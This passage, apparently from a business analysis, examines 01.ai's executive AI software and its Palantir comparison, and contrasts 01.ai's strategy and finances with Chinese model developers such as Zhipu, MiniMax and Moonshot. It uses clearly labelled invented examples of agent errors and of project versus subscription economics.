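The announcement also claims that Boss AI distils management lessons from conversations Lee and his colleagues have had with about a thousand chief executives. It does not explain what form these lessons take in the software. They could be anything from written instructions to fine-tuning examples.

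TopSales AI runs on top of a client's existing sales software. An ordinary customer database records a deal's stage and value, but the customer's doubts may be in meeting notes, and a factory's lack of capacity may be recorded in another system. TopSales AI combines this information to assess whether a deal deserves more of the client's time. It also records why deals succeed or fail, so its later assessments reflect the client's experience.

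Investor AI has perhaps the clearest task. It compares the documents in a proposed investment and looks for contradictions, such as different sales figures in the business plan and the accounts. It links each conclusion to its source, so an analyst can check a reported contradiction in minutes. Verifying a judgement by Boss AI that a team is losing motivation is much harder.

In *TrueNorth Enterprise AI*, 01.ai advises clients to introduce these products gradually by choosing the problem most worth solving, connecting the relevant systems and meetings, and expanding only after the software has helped with one real decision.

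### An invented example: why are deliveries late?

In this example, which uses an invented company and figures, the chief executive of an industrial pump manufacturer asks Boss AI why so many deliveries were late in the third quarter. A general chatbot could only list common causes. Boss AI should be able to find the cause at this company, but it can make mistakes at several steps.

An agent starts with the order system, where it finds that 180 of the 1,000 orders due in the quarter shipped after their due dates. However, when a delivery slips, the sales staff agree a new date with the customer and type it over the old one. Nobody told 01.ai's engineers about this habit, so the agent reports 180 late orders. Its arithmetic is correct, but 260 orders were late by the dates the company originally promised.

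The agent then groups the 180 late orders by the reason that the factory recorded:

| Recorded reason (invented data) | Late orders |
|---|---|
| Breakdown on the coating line | 60 |
| Waiting for castings from North River Foundry | 50 |
| Waiting for castings from NR Casting | 40 |
| Delay by the haulage company | 30 |

North River Foundry and NR Casting are the same supplier, which the purchasing department entered twice. If the ontology links the two entries, castings account for 90 late orders, half of the total. If it does not, the coating line looks like the biggest problem, and the chief executive may spend money repairing the wrong thing. Software that merges similar names can also make the opposite mistake and join two unrelated suppliers.

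Even if the ontology is right, the agent needs the right permissions to find out why the castings were late. In this example, the finance department began paying suppliers after 90 days instead of 30 in June, and the foundry replied by email that it would serve prompt payers first. The chief executive has the right to see both facts. But if the engineers gave the agent access only to production and purchasing records, it would blame the foundry, and nothing in its answer would show that it lacked the finance department's files and email. If the permissions were too loose, a factory manager who asked the same question could read confidential financial correspondence.

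Given all the records, the model's answer is that late payment caused the late castings. This is plausible, but the dates alone do not prove it, because the foundry may also have had a furnace failure in July. A language model can present a reasonable guess as fact or misread the email. Boss AI is supposed to attach its evidence, but users have to open it to catch such errors.

Finally, the agent suggests paying the foundry sooner and drafts a message to the head of finance. A wrong diagnosis costs the company money if agents can change payment dates themselves, but only leads to a short conversation if a person has to approve the message.

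Small error rates compound in a chain like this. Suppose the system gets each of five things right 95% of the time: the definition of "late", the links between records, the permissions, the search for evidence and the conclusion. If the errors are independent, all five will be right only about 77% of the time (0.95 to the fifth power). 01.ai's product pages give no error rates, so Boss AI may do better or worse.

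### The comparison with Palantir

Lee calls 01.ai "the Palantir of China". Palantir is an American software company, founded in 2003, that became known for its work with intelligence agencies and the military and later sold to large businesses too. It calls the central part of its software the "ontology". In it, engineers define types of object, such as an aircraft or a customer order, their properties, and the links between them. They also define actions, such as moving an order to another factory, and specify who may take them and under what conditions.

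Palantir reasons that every decision combines data, logic for weighing it, and an action. Ordinary analytics systems cover the data and perhaps part of the logic. They do not record why a manager chose one option or what happened next, so the organisation cannot easily learn from the decision. In Palantir's ontology, a planner can view an order, run a forecast, move the order and send the change back to the factory's systems, all in one place.

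Palantir also made the forward-deployed engineer well known. This engineer makes many features work for one customer, often at the customer's site, whereas an ordinary product developer builds one feature for many customers. When the same need keeps coming up, Palantir's product teams can build a general version of what the forward-deployed engineers have made.

01.ai has adopted both ideas. Its engineers do much the same work as Palantir's, breaking down what the client needs, connecting data, building prototypes and testing them on site. Like 01.ai, Palantir relies on other companies' language models, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which it connects to a client's ontology. Lee told Song that the deeper similarity is in purpose, because both companies try to change a client's revenue, profit and risk, not just speed up a single task.

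The comparison with Palantir is weaker for the products themselves. Palantir spent many years developing its software for connecting data and controlling access before language models became useful, whereas 01.ai launched Wance AI in July 2026. 01.ai calls its version of the ontology "Ontology 2.0", but its product pages do not make clear what is new. The separate "satellite navigation" is not obviously an advance, since Palantir's ontology also changes as new data come in.

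Lee told reporters at the launch that Palantir has nothing like 01.ai's three executive applications, and that 01.ai would sell in countries Palantir does not cover. The first difference is smaller than it sounds, since 01.ai's applications also need engineers to set them up for each client. A clearer difference is that 01.ai often begins with strategy consulting, so its products depend on good advice as well as good software. Lee told Song that 01.ai charges less than McKinsey and also builds the systems it recommends.

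### Why Lee sells to chief executives

Chinese business people call the person in charge the "number one position" (一号位). 01.ai markets its three applications under this name and extends the term to anyone responsible for an important result, such as the head of sales.

Lee says that chief executives proudly tell him how many agents their companies have built, but usually fall awkwardly silent when he asks how the agents have affected their financial statements. He thinks the companies chose the wrong tasks, because an agent that handles customer service or legal paperwork may save a few salaries but leaves the company about as competitive as before.

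Yao Can, 01.ai's head of product, expresses this as a formula in which improvement in financial results equals execution efficiency multiplied by decision quality. The formula is more a slogan than mathematics, since neither quantity has a unit. Yao adds that a company heading in the wrong direction does more damage the faster it goes, which fits the formula only if decision quality can be negative.

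Lee concludes that the chief executive has to lead. Important decisions involve several departments, and only the person at the top can make every department share data and change how it works. He also expects middle managers to resist, and they have reason to. He told Song that managers who only pass information up and down will no longer be needed. *AI Native*, 01.ai's page about Lee's 2026 book of the same name, recommends appointing a chief AI officer who reports directly to the chief executive, and judging AI projects by revenue, margin and cash flow. Lee said in July that companies that failed to adapt risked becoming obsolete within three years, according to Caixin's *Kai-Fu Lee Says AI Will Soon Reshape Corporate Reporting and Management* (2026).

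The argument also suits 01.ai commercially. Lee told Song that projects for a single department usually go out to tender for between a few hundred thousand and a few million yuan, and that 01.ai did not want work that lost money every time. Chief executives can approve much larger contracts. Lee also found that their problems are similar across industries, so 01.ai could sell much the same management product to a mining company and a farming group. He estimates that 10% to 15% of his approaches end in a sale. Management software does better than pure consulting because clients see its value more easily.

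Some outside evidence fits Lee's complaint. Caijing's *杭州国资投资数亿元，李开复的零一万物加速冲刺IPO* (2026), which the site labels as company publicity, cites a McKinsey survey in which 80% of companies thought AI had made individual employees more productive, but only 6% thought it had changed their operating profit by more than 5%. These figures show that gains for individuals seldom turn into large gains in profit, but not that projects led by chief executives do any better. Companies whose chief executives take a close interest in AI may simply be better run.

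A harder problem is that Boss AI gets its information from the same people whose reports it is supposed to bypass. A salesperson who exaggerates to a manager can also exaggerate in the customer database. Combining sources gives some protection, because a false entry may conflict with an email or an unpaid invoice. But employees who know that the chief executive's software reads their meetings and messages may have their frank conversations elsewhere, leaving Boss AI with worse records than the ones 01.ai used to design it.

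### Results at 01.ai and its clients

01.ai tested the products on itself first. At the launch, it cited internal data to say that its orders had grown fivefold since it began using them and that it was turning many more sales leads into contracts. The company gave no starting date, and it is not known to have compared staff who used the products with staff who did not.

Other causes could easily explain the growth. When Song asked Lee two weeks before the launch what was driving orders, Lee said the biggest factor was that 01.ai had found ways to win large contracts, such as projects with local governments in Wuhan and Neijiang. He did not mention the software. Song's article also gives totals of about 500 million yuan for 2025 and 1.5 billion for 2026, a threefold rise, so the fivefold figure must cover a different period or count something else. Boss AI may well have helped 01.ai's salespeople,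 but the figure doesn't measure how much.

There is less information about other users. Caijing reported in October 2026 that large manufacturers and leading Chinese investment firms were using or testing the products, and that 01.ai's engineers had worked with a major international energy company and a multinational insurer. Caijing named none of them and gave no results. 01.ai's *News* page names many organisations, but mostly in headlines about visits, awards and agreements. One award came from the consultancy Frost & Sullivan, which listed Wance AI among ten AI agents with commercial potential. Frost & Sullivan is also 01.ai's partner in a scheme to train forward-deployed engineers, so it is not fully independent.

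The most specific figures for a named client concern Charoen Pokphand, the Thai food and farming group. It and 01.ai set up a joint venture, Wanfeng Intelligence, to bring AI to farms. Under the heading "Key Outcomes", 01.ai writes that the venture's system is increasing automation from 20% to 40% and lowering the animals' death and culling rate by 5%. These are probably targets, since the venture was new in mid-2026 and the same list includes signing ceremonies and meetings with presidents. It is also unclear whether 5% means a twentieth of the existing rate or five percentage points, which would usually be a far larger improvement.

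The system for Charoen Pokphand is a farming project, not an installation of Boss AI, so even good results there would be little evidence that software for chief executives is valuable. But the farming system would be easier to test. Large farms routinely count dead animals, so the group could install the system in some barns, leave similar barns unchanged and compare the losses.

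## The case for continuing to train: Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and DeepSeek

Five other Chinese start-ups kept training general models after 01.ai stopped. At least two of them are growing quickly, although Lee's premises imply that most should be struggling, because training is expensive and clients can download good models for free. In the first half of 2026, Zhipu's revenue was five times what it was a year earlier, and MiniMax's almost quadrupled. Both companies now earn most of their revenue by charging for use of models they trained themselves.

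| Company | What it trains | How it earns money | Latest revenue | Main models of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | GLM language models, mainly for programming and agents | API, coding subscriptions, on-premises projects | 954 million yuan in the first half of 2026, up 400% | GLM-5.3 |
| MiniMax | Language and video models | API, consumer apps | $117 million in the first half of 2026, up 283% | M3 |
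| Moonshot | Kimi language models | API, subscriptions | Annual rate above $1 billion in August, from $300 million in June | Kimi K3, K3.1 Pro |
| StepFun | Step language, image and speech models | API, supply to phone and car makers | No comparable figure | Step 3.5 Flash |
| DeepSeek | Language models | API | No comparable figure | V4 series |

### What a company gains by owning its model

Zhipu has made the fullest argument for owning a model. In its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, published under its registered name, Knowledge Atlas Technology, management writes that the commercial value of AI equals the "upper bound of intelligence" multiplied by the number of tokens that customers consume. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so nobody can calculate this, but the formula resembles price times quantity. A company can charge more per token for a better model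 because it finishes work that cheaper models cannot, and customers use it more because they trust it with longer tasks.

01.ai benefits from neither effect directly. Once it has installed DeepSeek on a client's machines, the client can use the model as much as it likes without needing anything more from 01.ai, so 01.ai generally has to win another contract to earn more. Zhipu earns more whenever its customers' programmers or agents do more work, and agents use many tokens because a single task may take dozens of calls to the model. MiniMax's demand from agents is growing faster than its number of users, according to 财经网's *MiniMax B 端收入增7倍 公司半年收入达去年全年1.5倍* (2026), which is company publicity.

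Owning the model also gives a company more control over its costs. Engineers settle a model's internal design before pretraining, and anyone who downloads the model later has to accept it. Zhipu says it halved the cost of running its models on long texts by having them attend only to the relevant parts. It also adapted the models to Chinese chips, which matters because the United States has restricted its access to advanced processors. Constellation Research's *Z.ai reports first half results, sales surge* quotes the company as saying it runs a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese chips and has cut its cost per token by 80% since the start of 2026.

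MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, thinks developers compete mainly on these design decisions. He told investors in August that a developer has to choose a model's size and architecture and decide how to divide computing power between the stages of training, according to 第一财经's *上半年收入超去年全年，MiniMax创始人：下一阶段拼速度和决策* (2026). Different choices lead to different technologies and, in his view, different businesses. He wants the next model, M3.1, to cost about a third as much to run as M3 did at its launch, and plans to pass on the saving in lower prices. 01.ai cannot set such a target for DeepSeek or Alibaba because it can only choose among finished models.

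A company that trains its own models also knows what it will release next and can prepare its products for the new model. 01.ai had no such warning in January 2025, when its clients began asking for DeepSeek within days of R1's release.

The argument about researchers is less certain. People who want to train large models will prefer a company that does so, but even DeepSeek, China's most admired laboratory, had trouble keeping them. *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush* (Gordon, 2026) mentions reports that DeepSeek took outside money for the first time in June partly because rivals were luring its researchers away with stock options. A company probably needs both its own model and a lot of money to recruit such people, most of whom 01.ai can do without.

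Recent progress also creates an opportunity for companies that start from somebody else's model. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 has the same architecture and number of parameters as GLM-5.2, but improved on it through more post-training. Much of this was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts long tasks and the training reinforces whatever led to success. Zhipu says this raised the share of programming jobs the model could complete from start to finish by more than 50%. Since Zhipu promised to release GLM-5.2's weights, another company could in principle have done the same work on them. It would have needed many practice tasks, a lot of computing power and engineers who could use both. 01.ai gave up most of those engineers when it gave up pretraining, so the advantage of the companies that kept training may lie as much in their teams as in their pretrained weights.

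### Charging for a model that anyone can download

These companies give away many of their own models and still charge for them, although Lee thought free models would leave little to earn from owning one. In Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Launch of GLM-5.2*, a notice to the Hong Kong stock exchange, Zhipu said it would release the model under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including commercial use. It also said it expected the model to increase paid calls to its API.

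Both can happen because running a large model is expensive even when the download is free. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as DeepSeek's V3. Few customers own enough hardware to run it, so most pay another company to do so. The developer is an obvious choice because it has had the most time to make the model run efficiently.

Other hosting companies can undercut a model's developer, and Moonshot wrote K3's licence with them in mind. A company that earns more than $20 million in twelve months from hosting K3 must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to *消息称月之暗面瞄准今年年底 20 亿美元年化收入* (杨, 2026). The article also cites a Reuters report that Moonshot was negotiating a 30% share of revenue with Microsoft, Amazon and Google. K3 is therefore free for most users but not for the largest hosts, and Moonshot could earn money from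 customers who never buy from it directly.

The companies that kept training their own models have also managed to raise their prices. In January 2026 Zhipu's chairman, Liu Debing, was still saying that charging one-seventh of what rivals did gave the company a clear advantage abroad, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN reported. In February Zhipu raised the price of its coding subscription by 30%. By March its API prices were 83% higher than at the end of 2025, and by the end of August the average price had doubled, while usage kept growing throughout.

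Zhipu credits the quality of its models for its ability to raise prices, but it also says that it has been short of computing power since February. In a shortage, suppliers can raise prices even when their products are ordinary. It is unclear how much of the increase Zhipu could keep if computing power became plentiful. Zhipu can evidently charge more for its best model than it could a year ago, but at the end of August it also felt the need to release a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, at about a tenth of GLM-5.2's price.

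### Zhipu's two businesses

Zhipu's total revenue is a poor comparison for 01.ai's because it comes from two different activities. Zhipu charges customers to use its models over the internet, and it also installs models and agents on clients' own systems, much as 01.ai does. The annual results give the figures for 2025, and 李's *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%* gives those for the half-years.

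| Revenue, million yuan | First half of 2025 | Whole of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open platform and API | 29 | 190 | 825 |
| General models, mostly installed on-premises | 148 | 366 | 67 |
| Enterprise agents | 14 | 166 | 56 |
| Total, with technical services | 191 | 724 | 954 |

In 2025 Zhipu still earned 534 million yuan, nearly three-quarters of its revenue, from on-premises projects. That was close to the 500 million yuan of orders that 01.ai reported for the year, although orders are not revenue. In the first half of 2026, Zhipu's on-premises revenue fell by a fifth from a year earlier, to about 129 million yuan, while its API revenue grew 28-fold.

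Some of Zhipu's on-premises clients were moving to its API, according to 市值榜's *智谱的增长，下一步看什么？* (2026), a column on the Chinese site Sina. This is a bad sign for 01.ai, which sells on-premises installation partly because companies want to keep their data in-house. Some companies are evidently willing to give that up when a supplier's online model is good enough.

The figures for on-premises work also give Lee some support. The whole decline came from general models, where revenue fell by more than half, while revenue from enterprise agents quadrupled. Zhipu describes these agents as models connected to a company's knowledge and tools, which makes them its closest equivalent to 01.ai's Wance AI. Clients were spending less on the bare model and more on software that puts it to work, which fits Lee's complaint that companies install a model and then find that nobody uses it. However, the amounts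 are small and project revenue is uneven. Zhipu earned more than nine-tenths of its 2025 agent revenue in the second half of the year, so the figures for the first half of 2026 are weak evidence about the full year.

Project work still has a higher gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, than the API. In 2025 Zhipu's gross margin was 52% on enterprise agents and 19% on the API. The API's margin rose to 25% in the first half of 2026. But the API has grown so much that it now contributes far more gross profit in total. Based on the reported margins, it produced about 200 million yuan in the first half of 2026, compared with about 50 million from everything else. In 2025 on-premises work produced 261 million yuan and the API 36 million.

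Zhipu's claims about prices and costs are hard to reconcile with that 25% margin. If the price of a token had doubled and its cost had fallen by 80% for the whole half-year, the margin would have been above 90%. Most of the savings probably came after June or applied to only some of the models. If the savings are real and last, the margin should rise sharply in the second half, unless cheap models such as GLM-5.3-Flash take much of the traffic.

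### MiniMax and Moonshot

MiniMax also came to rely on its API, but it started with consumer apps. In the first half of 2025, apps such as the video generator Hailuo AI brought in 70% of its revenue. A year later, the API and other services for businesses brought in 63%, or $73.9 million, according to 卜 in *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%*. App revenue still doubled, to $42.6 million. MiniMax was thus growing in the consumer market, which 01.ai had left because of the big technology groups, though its sales to developers grew faster.

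The company's main language model, M3, is for programming and agents. It came out only in June, so it can't explain much of the first-half revenue. Yan said MiniMax uses about four times as much computing power to train text models as to train video models. Its video model, H3, followed on 31 July as an open release. By the company's count, users downloaded H3 24 million times within a month and published more than 300 modified versions, which is impressive publicity but doesn't itself bring in revenue.

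Yan also said that MiniMax's annualised revenue exceeded $800 million in August. Companies usually calculate annualised revenue by multiplying the latest month's revenue by twelve. On that basis, MiniMax would have earned about $67 million that month, more than half of what it earned in the previous six months. 财新网's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026) reported that Zhipu's equivalent figure for August was $1.6 billion. That implies about $133 million in one month, almost as much as in the first half of the year.

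These rates show how fast sales were growing, but they aren't forecasts. A software company with annual subscriptions can count on much of next year's revenue, whereas customers who pay by the token can leave at any time. Zhipu recorded almost 90% of its first-half revenue as customers used its services.

Moonshot provides the clearest link between a new model and new revenue. In mid-June 2026 its annualised revenue passed $300 million, more than 70% of it from the API, according to 钛媒体's *Kimi估值升至315亿美元，ARR突破3亿美元，收入曲线现Anthropic早期特征*. Kimi K3 came out in July, performed near the top of several benchmarks and cost far less to use than the best American models. By August annualised revenue was above $1 billion. Both revenue figures come from what Moonshot told investors while raising money, and it has published no accounts to confirm them, but the increase is too large to be explained by rounding.

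K3 soon attracted more customers than Moonshot could take. 钛媒体's *ARR 3亿美元的Kimi，为什么还在追着投资人要钱？* reported that the company stopped accepting new users on the evening of 19 July, within days of the release. It presumably lacked the computing power to serve them. To make money from a good model, a company must also pay to run it at scale, an expense that 01.ai largely leaves to its clients.

Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on 23 October. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as a further-trained version of K3 with about 3 trillion parameters. On an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, it scored higher than DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and models from Xiaomi and Meta. Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. A month later, Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that K3.1 Pro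 was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Lee had expected a larger gap, with Chinese developers about six months behind the Americans.

### StepFun and DeepSeek

StepFun and DeepSeek add less to the commercial case. StepFun, based in Shanghai, makes models that handle text, images and speech, and works with phone and car manufacturers to build them into products. In February 2026 it released Step 3.5 Flash, an open-weight model designed to run agents cheaply. CnTechPost's *Chinese AI startup StepFun reportedly plans Hong Kong IPO* reported that investors put more than 5 billion yuan into the company in a round that closed early that year. The investment is evidence that investors still believed in training, but it doesn't show that customers would pay for the resulting models.

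DeepSeek has been the most influential of the five, but it offers the least evidence on whether owning a model is good business. It sells cheap access to its models, but its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also runs the hedge fund High-Flyer, which alone could have funded years of research. DeepSeek could therefore give away V3 and R1 without first working out how to recover their cost. Lee included it among the likely survivors for much the same reason that he included Alibaba. A start-up without a hedge fund can learn a good deal from DeepSeek about training models cheaply, but not much about how to finance them.

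### Baichuan and medicine

Baichuan took a third route. It had trained general models since 2023, but after DeepSeek's rise it concentrated on medicine, where it hoped specialised training would matter more than size. A company that narrows its field this way can keep a research team without competing with Alibaba on everything.

Baichuan, though known as a model company, has moved closer to 01.ai's method. It trained its first medical model, Baichuan-M1, from scratch and released it in January 2025. For Baichuan-M2, released that August, it added medical training to Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5, according to its own description of the model. Like Lee, Baichuan found that it could leave the most expensive stage of training to another company. It still does much more to a model than 01.ai normally needs to, using simulated patients and detailed medical marking schemes.

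### Lee's reply and the results of 2026

Lee would answer that growing sales do not settle whether start-ups should keep training models. He argues that a start-up that competes on spending will eventually lose to companies that can spend more, and he was still saying so in July 2026, when Zhipu and MiniMax were already growing quickly.

Lee's least accurate claim has been that free models leave companies little to earn from their own. Zhipu raised its prices while free alternatives multiplied, and Moonshot's revenue rate more than tripled within about two months of K3's release. Lee may have been right that a model 1% better hardly matters, but customers paid for larger differences, especially in programming, where they could see whether the work was finished.

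Lee was also too pessimistic about investors. He had told LatePost that they would abandon a start-up whose losses reached five times its revenue. Zhipu's losses were about twelve times its revenue in the first half of 2025, and investors still bought its shares in January 2026. By the first half of 2026 the ratio had fallen to about two for Zhipu and three for MiniMax, mostly because revenue had grown.

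The results give more support to his argument about resources. Zhipu and MiniMax each spent more than twice their revenue on research in the first half of 2026, and neither has what The Information called an older "cash-cow" business to cover the difference. They also can't safely slow down. Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, told investors that rankings of programming models change by the week or month and that no model stays first for long (科创板日报, *智谱业绩会：相较收入增速，收入构成，下一代基座模型已在推进*, 2026). A company in that position has to keep paying for its next model before it has earned back the cost of the last one.

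On the same call, Zhipu's management said that adding parameters was bringing diminishing returns. Lee had said the same about scaling in January 2025, and took it as a reason to leave large models to others. Zhipu concluded instead that a start-up could keep up by training more cleverly. GLM-5.3 improved without getting larger, which is good evidence for Zhipu's view, at least for now.

Zhipu's year doesn't show that 01.ai could have done as well. In 2024 Zhipu had about three times 01.ai's revenue, and dozens of other companies entered the "war of 100 models" in 2023 without ending up like either of them. The success of Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot shows that a start-up could keep training models and find paying customers, which Lee doubted, but not that a typical start-up was likely to succeed.

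The large companies that Lee expected to win are among Zhipu's customers. Zhipu says that nine of China's ten biggest internet companies have built GLM into their products, and that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent added GLM-5 within a day of its release. This reflects well on Zhipu because all three train their own models, but it also makes Zhipu vulnerable. Daily calls from its ten largest customers grew 98-fold between the start of 2026 and late August, while token use across the platform grew a little over 40-fold. Calls and tokens are different measures, but the gap suggests that Zhipu increasingly depends on a few big customers, any of which could switch to its own model if that model were good enough.

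## Can tailored projects become a profitable software business?

01.ai has to tailor its software to each client, while Zhipu can sell the same model to every customer. 01.ai's future profits therefore depend on whether later projects cost much less than the first ones. If they do, 01.ai can become a software company. Otherwise, it is a consultancy that owns some software, and it can grow only about as fast as it hires.

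Lee has disclosed 01.ai's 2025 orders and revenue, but not its profit, gross margin or number of clients. His critics therefore judge the business by the record of earlier Chinese AI companies, while Lee prefers to compare it with Palantir.

### The sceptics' case

Ermao (二毛), who wrote the sceptical Huxiu essay of July 2026, thinks clients buy from 01.ai mainly because of Lee. The hardest part of selling to large companies is getting access to them. Other AI suppliers try to get it through office software, customer databases or a long series of tenders, whereas Lee asks for a meeting, and few chief executives refuse him. Ermao compares 01.ai to a consultancy built around one star partner. Such a firm's clients trust the partner and would follow that person elsewhere, and the firm is slow to develop abilities of its own.

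Ermao's next objection is that 01.ai still builds each project by hand. Lee often promises to avoid the fate of earlier "project-based" AI companies, but work that depends on engineers serving one client closely is hard to reuse for another. Lee's May 2026 speech, which Huxiu published in full, gives this some support. He praised engineers who had gone down a mine or into chicken sheds, and salespeople who had moved to a client's city to win an order. This dedication probably pleases clients, but it is expensive, and little of what engineers learn about mining applies to chicken farming.

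Large clients are also slow to pay. They usually hold back part of the price until they have accepted the system, which can take a long time when nobody has built one like it before. In 虎嗅's *曾经最像“中国OpenAI ”的公司，开始赚政府的钱* (2026), Huang Xiaobin adds that clients tend to ask for more as a project goes on, which raises the supplier's costs. Huang also warns that 01.ai's orders come from a small number of government and corporate clients, and counts at least six senior managers who left in its first three years.

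These problems make one another worse. A client that trusts Lee will ask him to solve its own problem, so the engineers have to build something new, and the next sale depends on Lee again. A company can report rising orders for years this way without ever making a profit.

### SenseTime and CloudWalk

Ermao's main evidence is the record of SenseTime and CloudWalk, two of the "four AI dragons", Chinese start-ups that became famous in the 2010s for face recognition and other image analysis. Both companies had advanced technology and large clients, but much of their work consisted of long projects for individual customers. According to the accounts Ermao cites, SenseTime lost 4.31 billion yuan on revenue of 3.77 billion in 2024, and CloudWalk lost 696 million on revenue of 398 million.

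SenseTime and CloudWalk both had lower revenue in 2024 than in 2021, so neither was still in its early growth. Their annual reports for 2021 gave revenue of about 4.7 billion yuan for SenseTime and 1.08 billion yuan for CloudWalk. CloudWalk's revenue had fallen by more than half by 2024.

SenseTime also had trouble collecting payment. In 2025, clients still owed it more than 3.3 billion yuan on bills over three years old, an amount equal to nearly 90% of its 2024 revenue. Accounting rules let a company record revenue when it does the work, even if the client has not paid. If the client never pays, the company has to write off the debt as a loss.

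SenseTime is a closer precedent for 01.ai on late payment than on losses. SenseTime spent heavily on research and its own computing centre, and 01.ai has given up most such spending. But 01.ai has taken on local governments as clients, and using DeepSeek or Qwen doesn't reduce the risk that they will pay late.

### What 01.ai has reported

| Measure | Figure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2024 | Just over 100 million yuan | Lee's statement |
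| Orders, 2025 | 500 million yuan | Lee's statement |
| Revenue, 2025 | 250 million yuan (about $35 million) | Audited, but 01.ai has not published the accounts |
| Orders, 2026 | 1.5 billion to 2 billion yuan | Lee's target; some reports say 01.ai had passed 1.5 billion by May |
| Staff | About 240 | July 2026 |
| Approaches to chief executives that lead to a sale | 10% to 15% | Lee's estimate |
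| Break-even | One quarter of 2027 | Lee's target |

01.ai's 2025 revenue was about two and a half times its 2024 revenue, and its enterprise revenue probably grew faster. Lee told 36Kr, in the interview that KrASIA translated, that about 70% of 2024 revenue came from enterprise clients. Most of the rest came from consumer products sold abroad, such as the productivity tool PopAi. If nearly all of the 2025 revenue came from organisations, enterprise revenue more than tripled in the year after 01.ai lost most of its training staff.

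Lee had expected revenue of about 100 million yuan in the first quarter of 2025. If 01.ai achieved that, its revenue was only about 150 million over the other nine months, or 50 million a quarter. Either the first quarter fell short of his forecast or business then slowed. Neither would be unusual for project work, because a single client that accepts work late can shift a large amount of revenue into the next quarter.

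The projects also seem to be large and few. Lee told Song that he had met more than 100 chief executives one to one in a year. At his success rate, those meetings would have produced 10 to 15 sales. If these sales accounted for all the 2025 orders, the average contract was worth between 33 million and 50 million yuan. This estimate is rough because the periods do not match exactly and other staff sell too. But Lee also speaks of projects worth tens of millions, and at that size 01.ai could lose a tenth of its orders if one client left.

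### Had orders passed 1.5 billion yuan by May?

Reports differ on whether 1.5 billion yuan is what 01.ai has sold in 2026 or what it hopes to sell. In his introduction to Lee's speech, Song wrote that orders had passed that sum by May. In the speech, Lee told his staff that they must win contracts worth 1.5 billion to 2 billion yuan during the year. Song gave both versions in his June interview. He described the contracts as already counted in his introduction, but called 1.5 billion this year's target in one of his questions, and Lee did not correct him.

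Later reports also conflict. A favourable article from July, *李开复：不止于“中国版Palantir”，零一万物想重新定义企业AI服务的边界* (贝隆, 2026), states that orders exceeded 1.5 billion yuan in the first five months of the year. In October, Caijing and the financial site Gelonghui described 1.5 billion yuan as 01.ai's target for 2026.

The sum is more likely to be a target. Lee probably wouldn't have set 1.5 billion yuan as the lower end of his goal for the whole year if 01.ai had already won that much in contracts by May. The October article in Caijing was company publicity, so its writers had good reason to announce that 01.ai had reached the goal. The larger count may also include outline agreements, or deals that 01.ai expected to sign. Lee told Bloomberg in July that signed orders were up three- to fourfold on the previous year, which fits a full-year total of 1.5 billion to 2 billion yuan.

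The difference matters because Huang uses the higher count to estimate revenue. 01.ai recorded half of its 2025 orders as revenue, so Huang applies the same ratio to 1.5 billion yuan and gets 700 million to 800 million. The method is crude even if the orders are real, because revenue in 2026 should also include some work left over from 2025, and some of the new contracts may run for several years.

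### Why 01.ai is not already profitable

Huang cites an industry estimate that 01.ai spends 200 million to 300 million yuan a year on staff. With revenue of 250 million yuan in 2025, its result before other costs would be between a loss of 50 million and a profit of 50 million. On Huang's revenue estimate for 2026, it would have at least 400 million yuan left after paying its staff. But Lee does not expect a break-even quarter until 2027, so either much of the revenue will come later or 01.ai has large costs besides salaries.

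Hardware may be a large expense for 01.ai, because it sells its own appliance to clients who run models on-premises. If a contract for 100 million yuan includes servers that cost 01.ai 60 million, only 40 million is left to pay for everything else, although the company may report the full amount as an order. 01.ai has not disclosed how much hardware its contracts contain. It may also pay for subcontractors, travel and rented computing power. The Hong Kong Economic Journal reported that the money from the listing would go partly to research and to the costly infrastructure that AI services need, so salaries are not the only large expense.

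Share options are another cost. In May Lee announced 20 million new options for staff and promised a considerably larger grant before the listing. Under Hong Kong's accounting standards, the company must record the value of such options as an expense, even though it pays no cash. Huang expects 01.ai to leave this expense out when it announces that it has broken even. The adjusted figure would not be the net profit in the company's accounts, but it would still show whether clients' payments cover the cost of running the business.

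A single break-even quarter would be weak evidence of a profitable business. Project-based companies can earn much of their annual revenue in one quarter, when several clients happen to accept their systems, and lose money in the other three.

The best evidence against the sceptics is Huang's report that nearly half of the 1.5 billion yuan is annual subscriptions. That would be unusual for a Chinese company selling AI to organisations, and Huang thinks it gives 01.ai a real chance of steady growth. But 01.ai launched Boss AI and its companion products in July, after this count, so most of the subscriptions were presumably for Wanzhi or for continuing services. A support contract that a client renews each year also counts as recurring revenue, but engineers have to do the work again each time. Software subscriptions are worth much more because serving the same client for a second year costs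 little.

### One order, two kinds of business

A hypothetical order for 30 million yuan shows the difference. In the first case, the supplier builds a custom system over two years. The client pays 20% at signing, 50% on acceptance at the end of the second year, and the remaining 30% in the third year. In the second case, the supplier installs a product it has already developed, and the client pays a subscription of 10 million yuan at the start of each year for three years. Direct costs are the costs of serving this client, mainly engineers' time.

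| Million yuan (invented) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Custom project** | | | | |
| Revenue | 15 | 15 | 0 | 30 |
| Direct costs | 12 | 8 | 1 | 21 |
| Gross profit | 3 | 7 | −1 | 9 |
| Cash from the client | 6 | 15 | 9 | 30 |
| Cash after direct costs | −6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| **Reusable product** | | | | |
| Revenue | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Direct costs | 7 | 2 | 2 | 11 |
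| Gross profit | 3 | 8 | 8 | 19 |
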